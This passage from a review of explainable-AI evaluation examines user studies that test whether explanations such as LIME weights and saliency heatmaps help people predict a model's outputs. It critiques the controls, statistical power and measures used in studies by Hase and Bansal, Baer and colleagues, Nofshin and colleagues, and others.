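In forward simulation, a participant predicts the model's output for a given input. Doshi-Velez and Kim specify that the right answer is whatever the model would output, even if the model is wrong. A participant who knows that the bank's network refuses everyone with less than a year in a job should predict a refusal for any such applicant, however creditworthy the applicant looks. A high score shows that the participant can predict the model's output on cases like those in the test.

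The test can mislead when the explanation reveals the answer. In the original version, participants see the input together with an explanation of the model's decision on it. LIME, a popular method that fits a simple weighted sum to the model's behavior around one input, displays the predicted probability of each outcome, so a participant can read off the decision without understanding the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, therefore explained the model's decisions on one set of inputs and tested people on another.

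Participants first saw 16 examples with the model's decisions but no explanations, then predicted its decisions on new cases. They then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. The data were film reviews and census records, and the explanations came from five methods. This version also tests memory, since participants could not look back at the examples, and some said they struggled to remember what they had learned.

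### Counterfactual simulation

Counterfactual simulation tests whether a person knows how the model's output depends on its input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, the person says what would have to change for the model to reach a different decision. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) uses this form. The participant alters one attribute and succeeds if the model's prediction flips. A loan applicant, for example, might propose halving her debt. Hase and Bansal instead showed people an edited case and asked for the model's new output, because people's own edits are harder to collect and check on a large scale.

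An accurate explanation of one decision may not help people predict the decision in an edited case. For example, a film review in Hase and Bansal's study called a film "bittersweet", and the model classified the review as positive. The Anchor method, which looks for a short rule that nearly guarantees the model's decision, gave that word as the reason. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", so the rule no longer applied. Across all methods, only 7 of 13 predictions on this item were right after people had seen the explanations.

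Researchers also have to decide how to handle cases where participants don't know what the model would output. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) lets participants say that they cannot infer the output, and separately scores how widely an explanation applies and how often the inferences drawn from it are right. Hase and Bansal required an answer every time. If people could skip cases and the score covered only the rest, an explanation that let them correctly infer the output in just one case in twenty would score highly.

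The easiest way to score well on a prediction test without understanding the model is to assume that its answer will stay the same. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict how the language model GPT-4 would answer altered versions of yes-or-no questions, first without and then with its explanation of its original answer. When the alteration only changed a quantity word, such as "all" to "some", people were right 82% of the time without the explanation. Many predicted the same answer as before, so the explanation could add little. When the alteration reversed an assumption in the question, accuracy was 36% without the explanation and 40% with it, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

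Across all seven kinds of alteration, accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Hong and Roth describe the improvement as consistent, but human accuracy fell for one kind of alteration and did not change for another. Some explanations also misled participants. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

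Hong and Roth also gave the test to a language model. Its answers matched people's yes-or-no predictions about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so it was a poor substitute for the participants.

### Stating the rule and rating one's own understanding

Asking people to describe the model's rule can reveal correct predictions that rest on a wrong idea, as some did in Popowski and colleagues' study. A correct description also applies to cases the test did not include. But some people can apply a pattern they cannot put into words, especially an unfamiliar visual one, and this test would undercount them. The results also depend on how the marker judges whether a vague phrase is close enough.

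Ratings of perceived understanding are the easiest measure to collect but the least informative about comprehension. In Hong and Roth's study, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale while accuracy rose by two percentage points. Hase and Bansal asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for a decision, then checked whether higher ratings went with more correct predictions. On the film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 out of 7 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. That range is too wide to justify using the ratings to measure how much an explanation helped, though it does not rule out a relationship.

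*Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, found the same split. Explanations made people feel they understood more, but had mixed effects on the understanding they could demonstrate. By the survey's classification, 22 of the papers asked people how well they thought they understood and 25 tested their understanding objectively. Only 9 did both, so few could compare the two in the same experiment.

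### What a test has to control

Even a well-chosen task measures the effect of an explanation only if the researcher rules out other ways to succeed.

The most basic control is to test people without explanations. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted the model's decisions on the census records about 71% of the time before they saw any explanations. Without that baseline, an accuracy of 75% with explanations might look successful even though the explanations had added very little. LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11 percentage points, but no other method clearly helped on either kind of data. When Hase and Bansal divided the results by type of test, only one method had a clear effect, a gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. They ran twenty comparisons in total, enough to expect one significant result by chance alone.

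The study attributes any gain to the explanations, but its participants also saw the examples and answered the questions a second time. A group that repeated both rounds without explanations would have shown how much of the gain came from practice.

The researcher must also know how well someone could score by guessing. If the bank refuses 80% of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal is right 80% of the time. Using equal numbers of approvals and refusals brings this down to 50%, but a person can still score higher by luck. On 20 such questions, about one guesser in fifty gets 15 or more right.

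Prior knowledge is harder to remove. A participant who knows which applicants usually repay their loans can predict the outputs of a fairly accurate model without learning anything about the model. Hase and Bansal chose equal numbers of cases that the model got right and cases that it got wrong for each of the two outcomes, so someone who always gave the true answer would score only 50%. Another solution is to use material that nobody has expectations about.

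Finally, participants must not see the model's answers for the cases they are predicting, or be able to work them out from the format of the explanation. They can see answers during training, since they need examples to learn from.

### The experiment with 200 people

The experiment in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, by Gregor Baer and three colleagues, uses most of these controls. In 2022, Colin and colleagues compared automatic scores for heatmaps with human performance, but they used images, where people may rely on what they recognise. Baer and colleagues used line graphs with unlabelled axes.

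A program generated each graph as a random walk of 200 points, a line that wanders up and down by chance, and added one extra peak or valley 30 points wide at a random position. An added peak made the series Class A, and an added valley made it Class B. Since the random walk produced peaks and valleys of similar size, people could not easily tell which one mattered. A heatmap over the line supposedly showed which part an AI had relied on, but the program had assigned the labels and no AI was involved. The researchers therefore knew exactly what a correct explanation was. With a real model, they would have had to estimate this with a disputed metric.

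Baer and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. In the first, the heatmap fully covered the decisive peak or valley. In the others, the program shifted it sideways, so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area overlapped the decisive region. At 70%, the highlight was about nine points out of place. They kept the colours, smoothness and noise the same, so that the less correct heatmaps did not look worse.

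Participants first predicted the class of 20 graphs and saw the AI's answer after each one. They then predicted 20 more without seeing the answers, and their score on these was the main result. Both sets had equal numbers of each class, so guessing would score .50 on average. Even a perfect heatmap showed only where to look, so participants had to discover that they should check whether the line there rose to a peak or fell to a valley.

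| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | .690 | .237 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | .625 | .179 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | .544 | .131 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | .525 | .125 | 2 |

The lower averages with less correct heatmaps came more from fewer people working out how to predict the AI than from everyone doing slightly worse. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 graphs right, which a guesser would do less than 1% of the time, while many of the others scored near chance. With heatmaps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody got more than 15 right. In the 55% group, even the standard deviation of scores was close to the .112 that guessing would produce.

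### The planned comparisons

Baer and colleagues registered five comparisons before they collected any data, and ran two tests on each. They used the first to check whether the less correct heatmaps lowered accuracy at all, and the second to check whether the data could rule out a drop of more than .10, which equals two extra errors in 20 graphs. The second test is needed because accuracy may have dropped even if the first test doesn't detect it.

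| Comparison | Difference in accuracy | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85% against 100% | −.066 | −.148 to .017 | Inconclusive |
| 70% against 100% | −.146 | −.222 to −.070 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 100% | −.165 | −.240 to −.090 | Meaningful reduction |
| 70% against 85% | −.081 | −.142 to −.019 | Meaningful reduction |
| 55% against 70% | −.019 | −.070 to .032 | No meaningful difference |

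A "meaningful reduction" is a statistically significant drop that might exceed .10, though this is not certain. The estimated drop from 85% to 70% is smaller than that.

The comparison between 85% and 100% failed both tests. Its confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from three extra errors in 20 graphs to a very slight improvement. The experiment was too small to determine whether people tolerate explanations that are 15% incorrect.

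Baer and colleagues planned for about 50 people per group, which they calculated would give 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 8.6 percentage points. The calculation assumed a standard deviation of .173, but in the group with fully correct heatmaps it was .237. With the observed standard deviations, the comparison between the 85% and 100% groups had 80% power only for a difference of about 10 points or more. Detecting the estimated difference of 6.6 points with the same power would take about 125 people per group.

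They interpret the lack of a further drop between 70% and 55% as a sign of a threshold, below which more errors make no difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because accuracy at 70% was already .544 and guessing gives .50. Accuracy could fall by only .044 unless the heatmaps actively misled people, so a drop of more than .10 was hardly possible. An easier task, on which people at 70% still did well, would test for a threshold better.

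The experiment had no group without heatmaps, so it cannot show whether the heatmaps at 70% and 55% were merely useless or distracted people from a pattern they might otherwise have found.

### Three measures that disagree

After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used. Of the 200, 37 named the right one, 126 named something else, such as the overall trend, and 37 reported no pattern or described only the heatmap. Two people marked the answers independently, agreed on 173, and settled the rest by discussion.

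About half of the people who predicted well also described the rule correctly. Of the 23 people who got at least 16 graphs right with fully correct heatmaps, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern. One open question is not enough to distinguish people who predicted well without grasping the rule from people who understood it but struggled to describe it. Some may have struggled because the material was abstract and half of the participants finished the entire study in about 12 minutes.

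People who described the rule correctly did not always predict well either. With heatmaps at 85%, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them got at least 16 graphs right. Perhaps they knew what to look for, but the heatmap highlighted an area slightly to one side of it. The graders may also have been generous, since even a brief mention of "peaks" could count as correct.

Participants also rated five statements about the explanations, including whether they understood how the AI worked. With fully correct heatmaps, 59% agreed that they did. When the heatmaps were 55% correct, 37% still agreed, although the group did about as well as guessing. The five ratings correlated strongly with each other (.65 to .83), so the questionnaire alone would look consistent. The ratings correlated with participants' accuracy at .28 to .43 in the group with fully correct heatmaps, but mostly near zero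 in the others. The exact sizes are uncertain because a correlation in a group of 50 has to reach about .28 to be statistically significant. The pattern still suggests that ratings are least useful when the explanations are poor.

### Adapting the design to stability

This experiment varied faithfulness, not stability, so it gives no direct evidence on whether stability predicts comprehension. It shows that a property researchers routinely optimise can have an uneven effect on people. Baer and colleagues suggest applying the same approach to other metrics, including robustness. Nofshin and colleagues varied the stability of explanations directly.

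When Baer and colleagues made the heatmaps less correct, they also made them less regular, because the program shifted each one left or right at random. At 70%, the decisive peak was sometimes nine points to the left of where the heatmap placed it and sometimes nine points to the right, so participants could not learn to correct for the error. Some of the loss in accuracy may have come from this irregularity, and the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of incorrectness.

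A small change to the materials could separate the effects of stability and faithfulness. One group would see heatmaps shifted nine points to the right, and the other would see heatmaps shifted nine points to the left or right at random. Every heatmap in both groups would be 70% correct. If the researchers altered a graph slightly and generated its heatmap again, the first group's highlight would stay in place, while the second group's would jump by 18 points about half the time. The first method would score much better on maximum sensitivity while being equally faithful, so any difference in accuracy between the groups would be evidence about stability. To imitate a model retrained with a new seed, the researchers could shift the heatmaps to the right during training and to the left during the test.

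A study that varied stability could not use fully correct heatmaps, because any shift in position would make them wrong. At 70% correctness, most of the original participants were close to guessing, which leaves little room to see an effect, so the researchers would need an easier pattern or a longer training phase. They would also need a group without heatmaps, to find out whether an unstable explanation is worse than none. If the effect of stability were about as large as the unresolved difference between 85% and 100% correctness, each group would need around 125 people.

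## An experiment that varied the stability of explanations

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) varied the stability of explanations and measured comprehension, though with a median of only 10 people per group. The paper calls stability "robustness" and defines it by the local Lipschitz ratio. It aimed to find out which properties of an explanation help people with which tasks. Earlier studies had mostly compared whole methods, and their results were hard to apply elsewhere. For counterfactual simulation, one study found LIME best and Hase and Bansal found a different method best, but neither established why.

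Nofshin and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2024 workshop of ICML, a machine learning conference, and revised the paper that September. There appears to be no published replication.

### Four types of explanation

Each explanation was a list of weights, one for each measurement the model received. To avoid stable but empty explanations, such as a list of zeros, Nofshin and colleagues made each explanation as faithful as they could while giving it the property they wanted to test. The table shows the result for two inputs to a simple classifier. For each input, the classifier uses only one of two measurements, and a third determines which. The fourth weight is in effect a constant. An arrow marks a weight that changes from the first input to the second.

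| Type | Required property | First measurement | Second measurement | Third measurement | Constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | None | −1.00 → 0 | −0.96 → −1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Robust | Weights stay the same | −0.85 | −0.82 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Sparse | Few weights other than zero | −4.00 → 0 | 0 → −1.00 | 0 | 2.00 → 0.50 |
| Sparse-robust | Both | −1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.57 |

The sparse explanation shows that the classifier used the first measurement in one case and the second in the other. The robust explanation gives the two measurements nearly equal weight both times, so it fits neither case exactly.

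The "robust" condition in this experiment is therefore extreme. Nofshin and colleagues used a single set of weights for all inputs, which gives a perfect Lipschitz ratio of 0. For the faithful explanations, the average ratio ranged from 15 to 272, depending on the model. The experiment compares explanations that never change with explanations that change a great deal. It doesn't test explanations of intermediate stability, where most real attribution methods would fall.

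The researchers also adjusted some explanations so that the types would differ only in the intended properties. For two of the three models, they multiplied the weights of randomly chosen sparse explanations by four to make them less stable. For the classifier in the table, sparse explanations were already perfectly faithful, so they gave the faithful explanations extra weights that cancelled each other out. These explanations still produced the right decision but now included measurements that the classifier had ignored. "Faithful" here means only that the weighted sum gives the right decision, a weaker meaning than most readers would expect.

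Participants noticed the difference in stability. In a survey at the end, those with robust explanations agreed most strongly that the information "does not change much".

### A long trend with short oscillations

Stability costs nothing if the model treats every input alike, because the most faithful explanation is then also constant. To create a conflict, Nofshin and colleagues wrote a function that follows a straight line over long distances but oscillates over short ones:

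$$f(x)=\sum_d \left[\,w_d\,x_d+5\sin(20\,x_d)\,\right]$$

Here $x_d$ is one measurement and $w_d$ is its long-term trend. The trends are 20, −1, −20 and 1. The sine term adds a ripple that moves the result by at most 5 in either direction but is steep. The slope at any point is $w_d+100\cos(20\,x_d)$, so for the measurement with a trend of 20 it swings between −80 and 120.

When the measurement is 0.15, the slope is −79, so a locally faithful explanation would show the measurement strongly lowering the result. At 0.30 the slope is 116, so the explanation would show the measurement raising it. The robust explanation gives the trend, 20, at both values. For a tiny change from 0.15, the local explanation is right and the robust one is wrong. But the robust explanation is right if the measurement rises by 1, because the measurement's contribution to the result then goes from 3.7 to 18.8.

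Nofshin and colleagues compare this function to a loan model whose recommendations depend closely on the individual applicant but follow some general trends, such as favouring a high credit score.

### Simulated users and alien patients

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers ran the experiment on simulated users. Each was a decision tree at most two questions deep, trained on 10 examples and given numbers rounded to one significant figure, to imitate what a person could learn and remember in one sitting. A second version of the tree had a limited "cognitive budget" and added up the effects of only the two largest weights.

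The simulations covered three tasks: forward simulation, counterfactual simulation and detecting a forbidden feature. In counterfactual simulation, one measurement changes and the user predicts only whether the output will rise or fall. In the forbidden-feature task, the user decides whether the model relied on a measurement it should not have used, as a bank employee might check whether gender influenced a loan decision. Three tasks, three functions and two kinds of simulated user gave 18 combinations. Ten showed differences between explanation types, and Nofshin and colleagues chose four of these to test on people.

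Participants, recruited online, played doctors treating aliens. They diagnosed an alien as healthy or sick, predicted whether its risk score would rise or fall, or checked whether another doctor had used the forbidden measurement, "glow". The explanations were attributed to an "alien researcher", with no mention of AI. This kept participants from relying on medical knowledge or being influenced by their opinions about AI.

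Of 287 people recruited, 156 passed questions that checked whether they could read the weights, so the results describe people who could already make sense of such a list. Each person did one task with one type of explanation. They studied 10 examples with the correct answers, wrote down a strategy, and then answered 30 new questions with explanations but without feedback. One version of the forward simulation task imitated a limited cognitive budget with a time limit and a recommended pace, which was 13 seconds per alien on one sample screen.

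### Results by task

The simulations predicted 17 differences between pairs of explanation types. Seven held for participants as a whole, and 13 held for those who scored above the median for their type of explanation.

| Task | Predicted best | All participants | Top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual simulation | Robust | Robust beat sparse but not faithful or sparse-robust | Robust beat all three others |
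| Forbidden feature | Faithful | Faithful beat all three others | Faithful beat all three others |
| Forward simulation | Faithful and sparse | Faithful beat sparse-robust | Faithful beat robust and sparse-robust |
| Forward simulation, timed | Sparse | No significant differences | Sparse apparently beat faithful |

Robust explanations did best in counterfactual simulation, where the model was the function with the trend and oscillations. The evidence that they beat the sparse-robust type is shaky even for the top half, because Nofshin and colleagues list that difference with a p-value of 0.01 but later describe it as not statistically significant. But the total of seven for all participants is only possible if the sparse-robust type also beat at least one of the two unstable types, which further favours stability.

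In the forbidden-feature task, the stable ("robust") explanations could hardly have worked, because they showed the same weight for glow every time while the right answer varied from alien to alien. The answer varied because the model switched between four sets of weights depending on another measurement, and some of these sets gave glow no weight. Sparse explanations failed because they showed only the two largest weights, so glow could appear as zero even when the doctor had used it. One participant noticed this in the examples and stopped trusting the researcher. Faithful explanations revealed the answer to anyone who checked whether the weight on glow was exactly zero.

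Forward simulation used the classifier from the table of weights and required the most arithmetic. On one sample screen, an alien has a core temperature of 90, a glow level of 40, an antenna length of 20 and a hearing score of 100, with weights of −0.13, −1, 0.6 and 0.5. The products are −11.7, −40, 12 and 50, which add up to 10.3. A total above zero means the alien is healthy. Nobody told participants to do this calculation, and only 15 of the 156 people in the study described it as their strategy.

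Even when calculated correctly, the weighted sum contradicted the classifier on 34% of the researchers' larger set of inputs with robust weights, compared with 7% with faithful ones. Yet among all participants, the difference between faithful and robust explanations had a p-value of 0.02, which was not significant after a correction for multiple tests. Sparse explanations were at least as accurate as faithful ones and needed less arithmetic, but they did not significantly beat robust ones even among the top half of participants.

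The paper is unclear about the timed version. None of the five predicted differences was significant when all participants were included, but Nofshin and colleagues also write that people did worse with faithful explanations than with sparse ones (p < 0.01). This presumably refers to the top half of participants, since the other tasks account for only 10 of the paper's 13 confirmed predictions.

### Stability or a correct account of the trend

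The counterfactual result is the best direct evidence that a more stable explanation can improve people's performance. But the robust explanations had another advantage in that task, because they correctly described what happens when a measurement changes a lot.

A sample screen shows a measurement falling by 15. With a trend of 20, this changes the risk score by 300, and the oscillation can alter that by at most 10. Even for measurements with a trend of 1 or −1, the trend contributes 15 and still determines the direction. If all the changes were that large, a participant with a robust explanation could get every question right by combining the sign of the weight with the sign of the change. For example, a positive weight and a fall in the measurement mean a lower score. Local slopes are a poor guide to the effect of such large changes. The slope at a random point has the same sign as the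 trend about 56% of the time for measurements with strong trends, and close to 50% of the time for those with weak trends.

The usual faithfulness metric doesn't capture this advantage because it only covers small changes around each input. The robust explanations were more faithful to the changes people had to predict, but their average error on this metric was 23.7, compared with 3.3 for the faithful explanations.

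Stability alone would not have produced the benefit. An explanation that always gave a weight of −20 to a measurement with a trend of 20 would be just as stable, but it would lead people to the wrong answer every time. Adding a group whose explanations were unstable but always had the correct sign, such as a weight that varied between 5 and 80, would help show whether participants benefited from constancy itself or only from correct signs.

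The closest to such a comparison is between the sparse and sparse-robust types. Both showed two weights, and their average errors were almost identical (23.90 and 23.93), but only the sparse-robust weights stayed the same. The top half of participants did better with the sparse-robust type (p < 0.01). But its fixed weights may also have described the trend better than the changing ones.

Some participants with robust explanations did well and described strategies based on rules that they seemed to have worked out from the examples, such as that a faster pulse lowers the risk. People with faithful or sparse explanations did this less often. Nofshin and colleagues suggest that an unchanging explanation is easier to ignore, which left people free to study the measurements. This may be why stability helped. But the robust explanation and the examples both supported the same rules, so a person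 who had memorised the weights might have described the same strategy. The study did not include a group with no explanations, which would have helped to settle this.

The idea that stable explanations are easy to ignore also fits an earlier study by Jesus and colleagues (2021), which Nofshin and colleagues cite. Experts in that study liked LIME's explanations least because the explanations varied so little from case to case.

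### Small groups and a selected top half

With 7 to 13 people per group, the experiment could only detect large effects. If scores varied as much as Baer and colleagues assumed in planning their study, a comparison of two groups of 10 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 19 percentage points, or almost six of the 30 questions. Correcting for multiple tests would lower that chance. The fact that robust explanations did not beat faithful ones among all participants is therefore weak evidence that the two were equally good.

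The researchers used the Brunner-Munzel test, which tests whether a random member of one group is likely to outscore a random member of the other. Karch (2021) recommends it as a default, so the choice is reasonable, but the researchers used only a one-sided version. They report that no result for people went against the simulations, but a one-sided test could not have shown such a result to be significant.

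Nofshin and colleagues had a reason to look at the top half separately. In forward simulation, some participants scored close to 30 out of 30 and others close to 15, as if people either worked out how to use the explanation or guessed. But they chose the top half by the same scores they then compared. The top half of a group of guessers would average about 17 out of 30. Discarding the low scores also makes each group look more uniform than it is, so ordinary tests understate the uncertainty. For bell-shaped scores in large groups, a one-sided test of averages at the 5% level would find a difference between the top halves of two identical groups about 11% of the time.

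Selection also reduced the groups to a median size of about five people. The 13 confirmed predictions are better read as a hypothesis about people who have learned to use an explanation. Testing that hypothesis would require identifying those people another way, such as by their performance on separate practice questions.

The researchers also selected the test questions instead of sampling them at random. They picked 10 that simulated users had answered correctly with the explanation predicted to be best, so that the expected effect had a chance to appear. They balanced these with 10 that simulated users had got wrong with that explanation and 10 on which the type of explanation had made no difference. This is fairer than choosing only favourable questions, but the size of any difference applies to this mixture and not to typical cases.

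The choice of functions matters more. Nofshin and colleagues state that they picked functions they knew would create trade-offs, then chose the task and function pairs in which simulated users had shown an effect. This is a sensible way to find out whether stability can ever matter to people, but it doesn't show how often stability matters for models people use. A real model with gentler oscillations might show no conflict between stable and faithful explanations.

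The contrast between tasks holds despite these objections. Across all participants, not just high scorers, people detected a forbidden feature better with faithful explanations than with robust ones, while the evidence from counterfactual simulation favors robust explanations. A single stability score could not have predicted both results, because the robust explanations had a perfect score of 0 in both tasks.

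### Other experiments with changing explanations

Other researchers have varied the consistency of explanations, but most measured trust. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) used a questionnaire about a machine that was learning a simple concept, with highlighted pixels as explanations, and found that explanations could appropriately influence trust in the machine. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) showed learning-science experts pairs of models whose explanations differed slightly or considerably, and trust fell noticeably when the difference was considerable. The experts were more forgiving when the same disagreement came from human teaching assistants.

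Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, more carefully isolated the effect of changing explanations. Participants received advice from an AI model while judging whether mushrooms were poisonous or whether borrowers would default on loans. Halfway through, the researchers updated the model. Its recommendations were the same for everyone, but how closely its new explanations resembled the old ones varied between groups.

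People noticed the changes, but there was no reliable evidence that the changes affected how often they followed the model's advice. For loans, which participants knew something about, trust and satisfaction rose when the new explanations agreed better with what people already believed and fell when they agreed less. A stability score would penalize changes of the same size equally, regardless of direction. Wang and Yin did not test whether people could predict the model, so their results concern the appeal of the explanations, not comprehension.

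By contrast, Microsoft's *Creating better AI partners* describes user experiments in which the model's own behavior changed. The human-AI team performed worse after an update that contradicted what people had learned about the model.

*Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) addresses comprehension more directly, with user studies of how well people remember and understand explanations of a model that predicts house prices. Bo, Hao and Lim argue that consistent explanations are easier to remember. A single fixed explanation with four weights requires a person to remember four numbers, whereas separate explanations for 20 houses could require 80. But a fixed explanation may be wrong about unusual houses.

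Bo and colleagues compromise by teaching a basic set of weights first and then showing only what changes for unusual cases. For example, a bathroom might add $17,000 to the price of most houses and a further $51,000 to the price of a large one. The explanation changes where the model changes, but people can reuse most of what they have learned. They compared this format with fixed explanations, a separate explanation for each house, and separate sets of weights for different groups of houses. These formats differ in faithfulness and in how much people have to remember, as well as in stability, so a difference in understanding between them would not isolate the effect of stability.

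## Automatic scores for heatmap explanations compared with human performance

Nofshin and colleagues designed their explanations to be stable or unstable. An easier approach is to score existing explanation methods automatically, test people with them, and see whether the methods with better scores help people more. Researchers have done this mostly with heatmaps over photographs, and they usually report that automatic scores predict human performance poorly. Most of these studies did not score stability, so those results don't count against stability metrics.

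### The scores and the tasks

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) scored three heatmap methods on four properties, including robustness to small changes in the input. Three older studies used scores other than robustness. The largest of these, *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), tested 1,150 people. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested 320 lay people and 11 experts, and *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning With and Without Humans* (Biessmann and Refiano, 2021) tested 62 people.

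| Study | Automatic scores | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Kares and colleagues | Faithfulness, robustness, complexity, overlap with the object | Estimated how accurately the classifier labels a class of images |
| Colin and colleagues | Faithfulness, complexity, visual similarity of the highlighted regions | Predicted the classifier's output for new images |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Three measures of overlap with the object | Judged whether the classifier's label was right |
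| Biessmann and Refiano | The classifier's own performance on partly hidden images | Named the emotion in a partly hidden face |

The first two tasks test comprehension of the model. Judging whether a label is right nearly does, but a person who recognises the bird in the photograph can judge the label without understanding the classifier. Naming an emotion requires no knowledge of the classifier.

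The choice of task may explain why different methods came out on top. Guided backpropagation, which tends to trace the edges of objects, helped people most in Biessmann and Refiano's test. In the test by Kares and colleagues, Grad-CAM, which colours whole regions, helped most. Edges make a face easier to recognise whether or not the classifier relied on them. (Biessmann and Refiano did not test Grad-CAM, so the results do not strictly conflict.)

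### The study that included robustness

Kares and colleagues recruited 166 graduates in information or communication technology and showed each of them heatmaps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. They expected people to prefer the more robust heatmaps.

Guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores overall, but Grad-CAM did most to improve people's estimates of the classifier's accuracy. This contradicted the prediction Kares and colleagues had registered before collecting data, that guided backpropagation would also do best with people. Some scores were associated with how well people did, but often in counterintuitive ways, and Kares and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot simply replace user studies.

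This is the most direct comparison of the four, but its overall result combines four properties and does not isolate robustness. Three methods are also too few to separate the properties, since a method that scores best on robustness may help people less because of another property of its heatmaps. For instance, heatmaps that mostly traced edges would probably change little under slight noise, because the edges stay where they are, so the method could score well on robustness whatever the classifier had learned.

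Trust and satisfaction did not differ between the methods. The target sample of 174 people was meant to be enough to detect a small-to-medium effect, but the standard formula for comparing three groups gives a required sample of more than 300, so the study could have missed modest differences in these ratings.

### Learning to predict a classifier from heatmaps

Colin and colleagues tested forward simulation with controls that Baer and colleagues' experiment lacked. One control group saw no heatmaps, and another saw heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the image regardless of the classifier. The other six groups each saw heatmaps from a different method. Participants studied five images with the classifier's outputs, then predicted its output for seven new images without heatmaps, and repeated this twice with fresh images. They could look back at the latest examples, which reduced the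 role of memory. Of the 1,150 people, 723 passed the screening, leaving about 30 for each group in each of three tasks.

In the first task, the classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. By the third session, people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted its output 84.1% of the time, compared with 62.9% for people without heatmaps. SmoothGrad and occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, also helped significantly.

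The second task used leaves from two plant families that non-experts cannot easily tell apart. SmoothGrad helped again, and so did plain gradients and integrated gradients, neither of which had helped significantly with the huskies. No method helped in the third task, where the classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

Colin and colleagues then compared each method's usefulness with three automatic scores. They defined usefulness as people's accuracy after studying the heatmaps divided by the accuracy of the group without heatmaps, combined across the three sessions.

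Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with a deletion score, which tracks how quickly the classifier's confidence falls as a program removes the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and if anything slightly less useful. They measured complexity by the size of the heatmap as a compressed image file, which is smaller for simpler pictures. Simpler heatmaps were clearly more useful for the huskies, but the results for the leaves were inconclusive, and Colin and colleagues call the overall relationship weak. With six methods, a correlation within one task has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level.

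The third score, which measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes look, did best. Heatmaps were less useful when the regions looked alike. Colin and colleagues argue that a heatmap shows where to look but not what to look for. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, the reader still has to work out which ear shape matters. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differ in the classifier, the subject and how much people already know. The score may have separated the fox task from the other two without identifying why heatmaps failed on it.

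### Weak correlations from weak tests

A low correlation between a score and human performance can mean either that the score is uninformative or that the experiment could not have detected a relationship. The results of both older studies that used familiar images are ambiguous in this way.

Nguyen and colleagues showed people a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence, with or without a heatmap, and asked whether the label was right. They scored each heatmap against a human-drawn box around the object. A heatmap passes the pointing game if its brightest point lies inside the box. Intersection over union is the area shared by the heatmap and the box, divided by the total area they cover. The localisation score is based on whether a box drawn around the heatmap's highlighted area has an intersection over union above 0.5 with the human-drawn box.

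For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the correlations with human accuracy were 0.21, 0.22 and 0.15 respectively. The correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM on dog breeds and for the other method on both sets of images.

These correlations compare individual images, 150 in each set, but only about two people saw each image with a given type of heatmap, so an image's measured human accuracy was usually 0%, 50% or 100%. This noise pulls the correlations towards zero. For example, if the true accuracy for an image averaged 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points, a true correlation of 0.35 would show up as about 0.22 with two answers per image.

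The comparison also included only images the classifier had labelled correctly, because the boxes mark the true object. Someone who accepted every label would have scored 100%. The correlations therefore cannot show whether better heatmaps help people catch the classifier's mistakes, where explanations matter most.

Heatmaps also made little difference to people's accuracy. On ImageNet, people who saw only the label and confidence were right 72.4% of the time. With heatmaps, averages ranged from 72.1% to 73.9%, and the lowest was for a method that highlights the main object without using the classifier. Because the three types of heatmap led to almost the same accuracy, there was little difference for an automatic score to predict. Small effects like this seem to be common. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of studies on heatmaps, found that they were mostly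 less helpful than confidence scores or other kinds of explanation.

Biessmann and Refiano showed people photographs of faces with only 5% to 60% of the pixels revealed, in the order that a heatmap method ranked them, and asked whether each face was angry or happy. The automatic score was the classifier's performance on the same partly hidden images. People did best with guided backpropagation and worst with plain gradients, but the classifier's performance gave no consistent ranking of the methods.

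But the classifier could hardly do the task. *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019), the longer first version of the paper, gives results for the classifier on the complete photographs that work out to an accuracy of about 59%. Always answering "happy" would have scored 61%, because 69 of the 114 faces were happy. A classifier that guesses cannot be used to identify which pixels are informative, so its failure to rank the methods is weak evidence about automatic scores in general.

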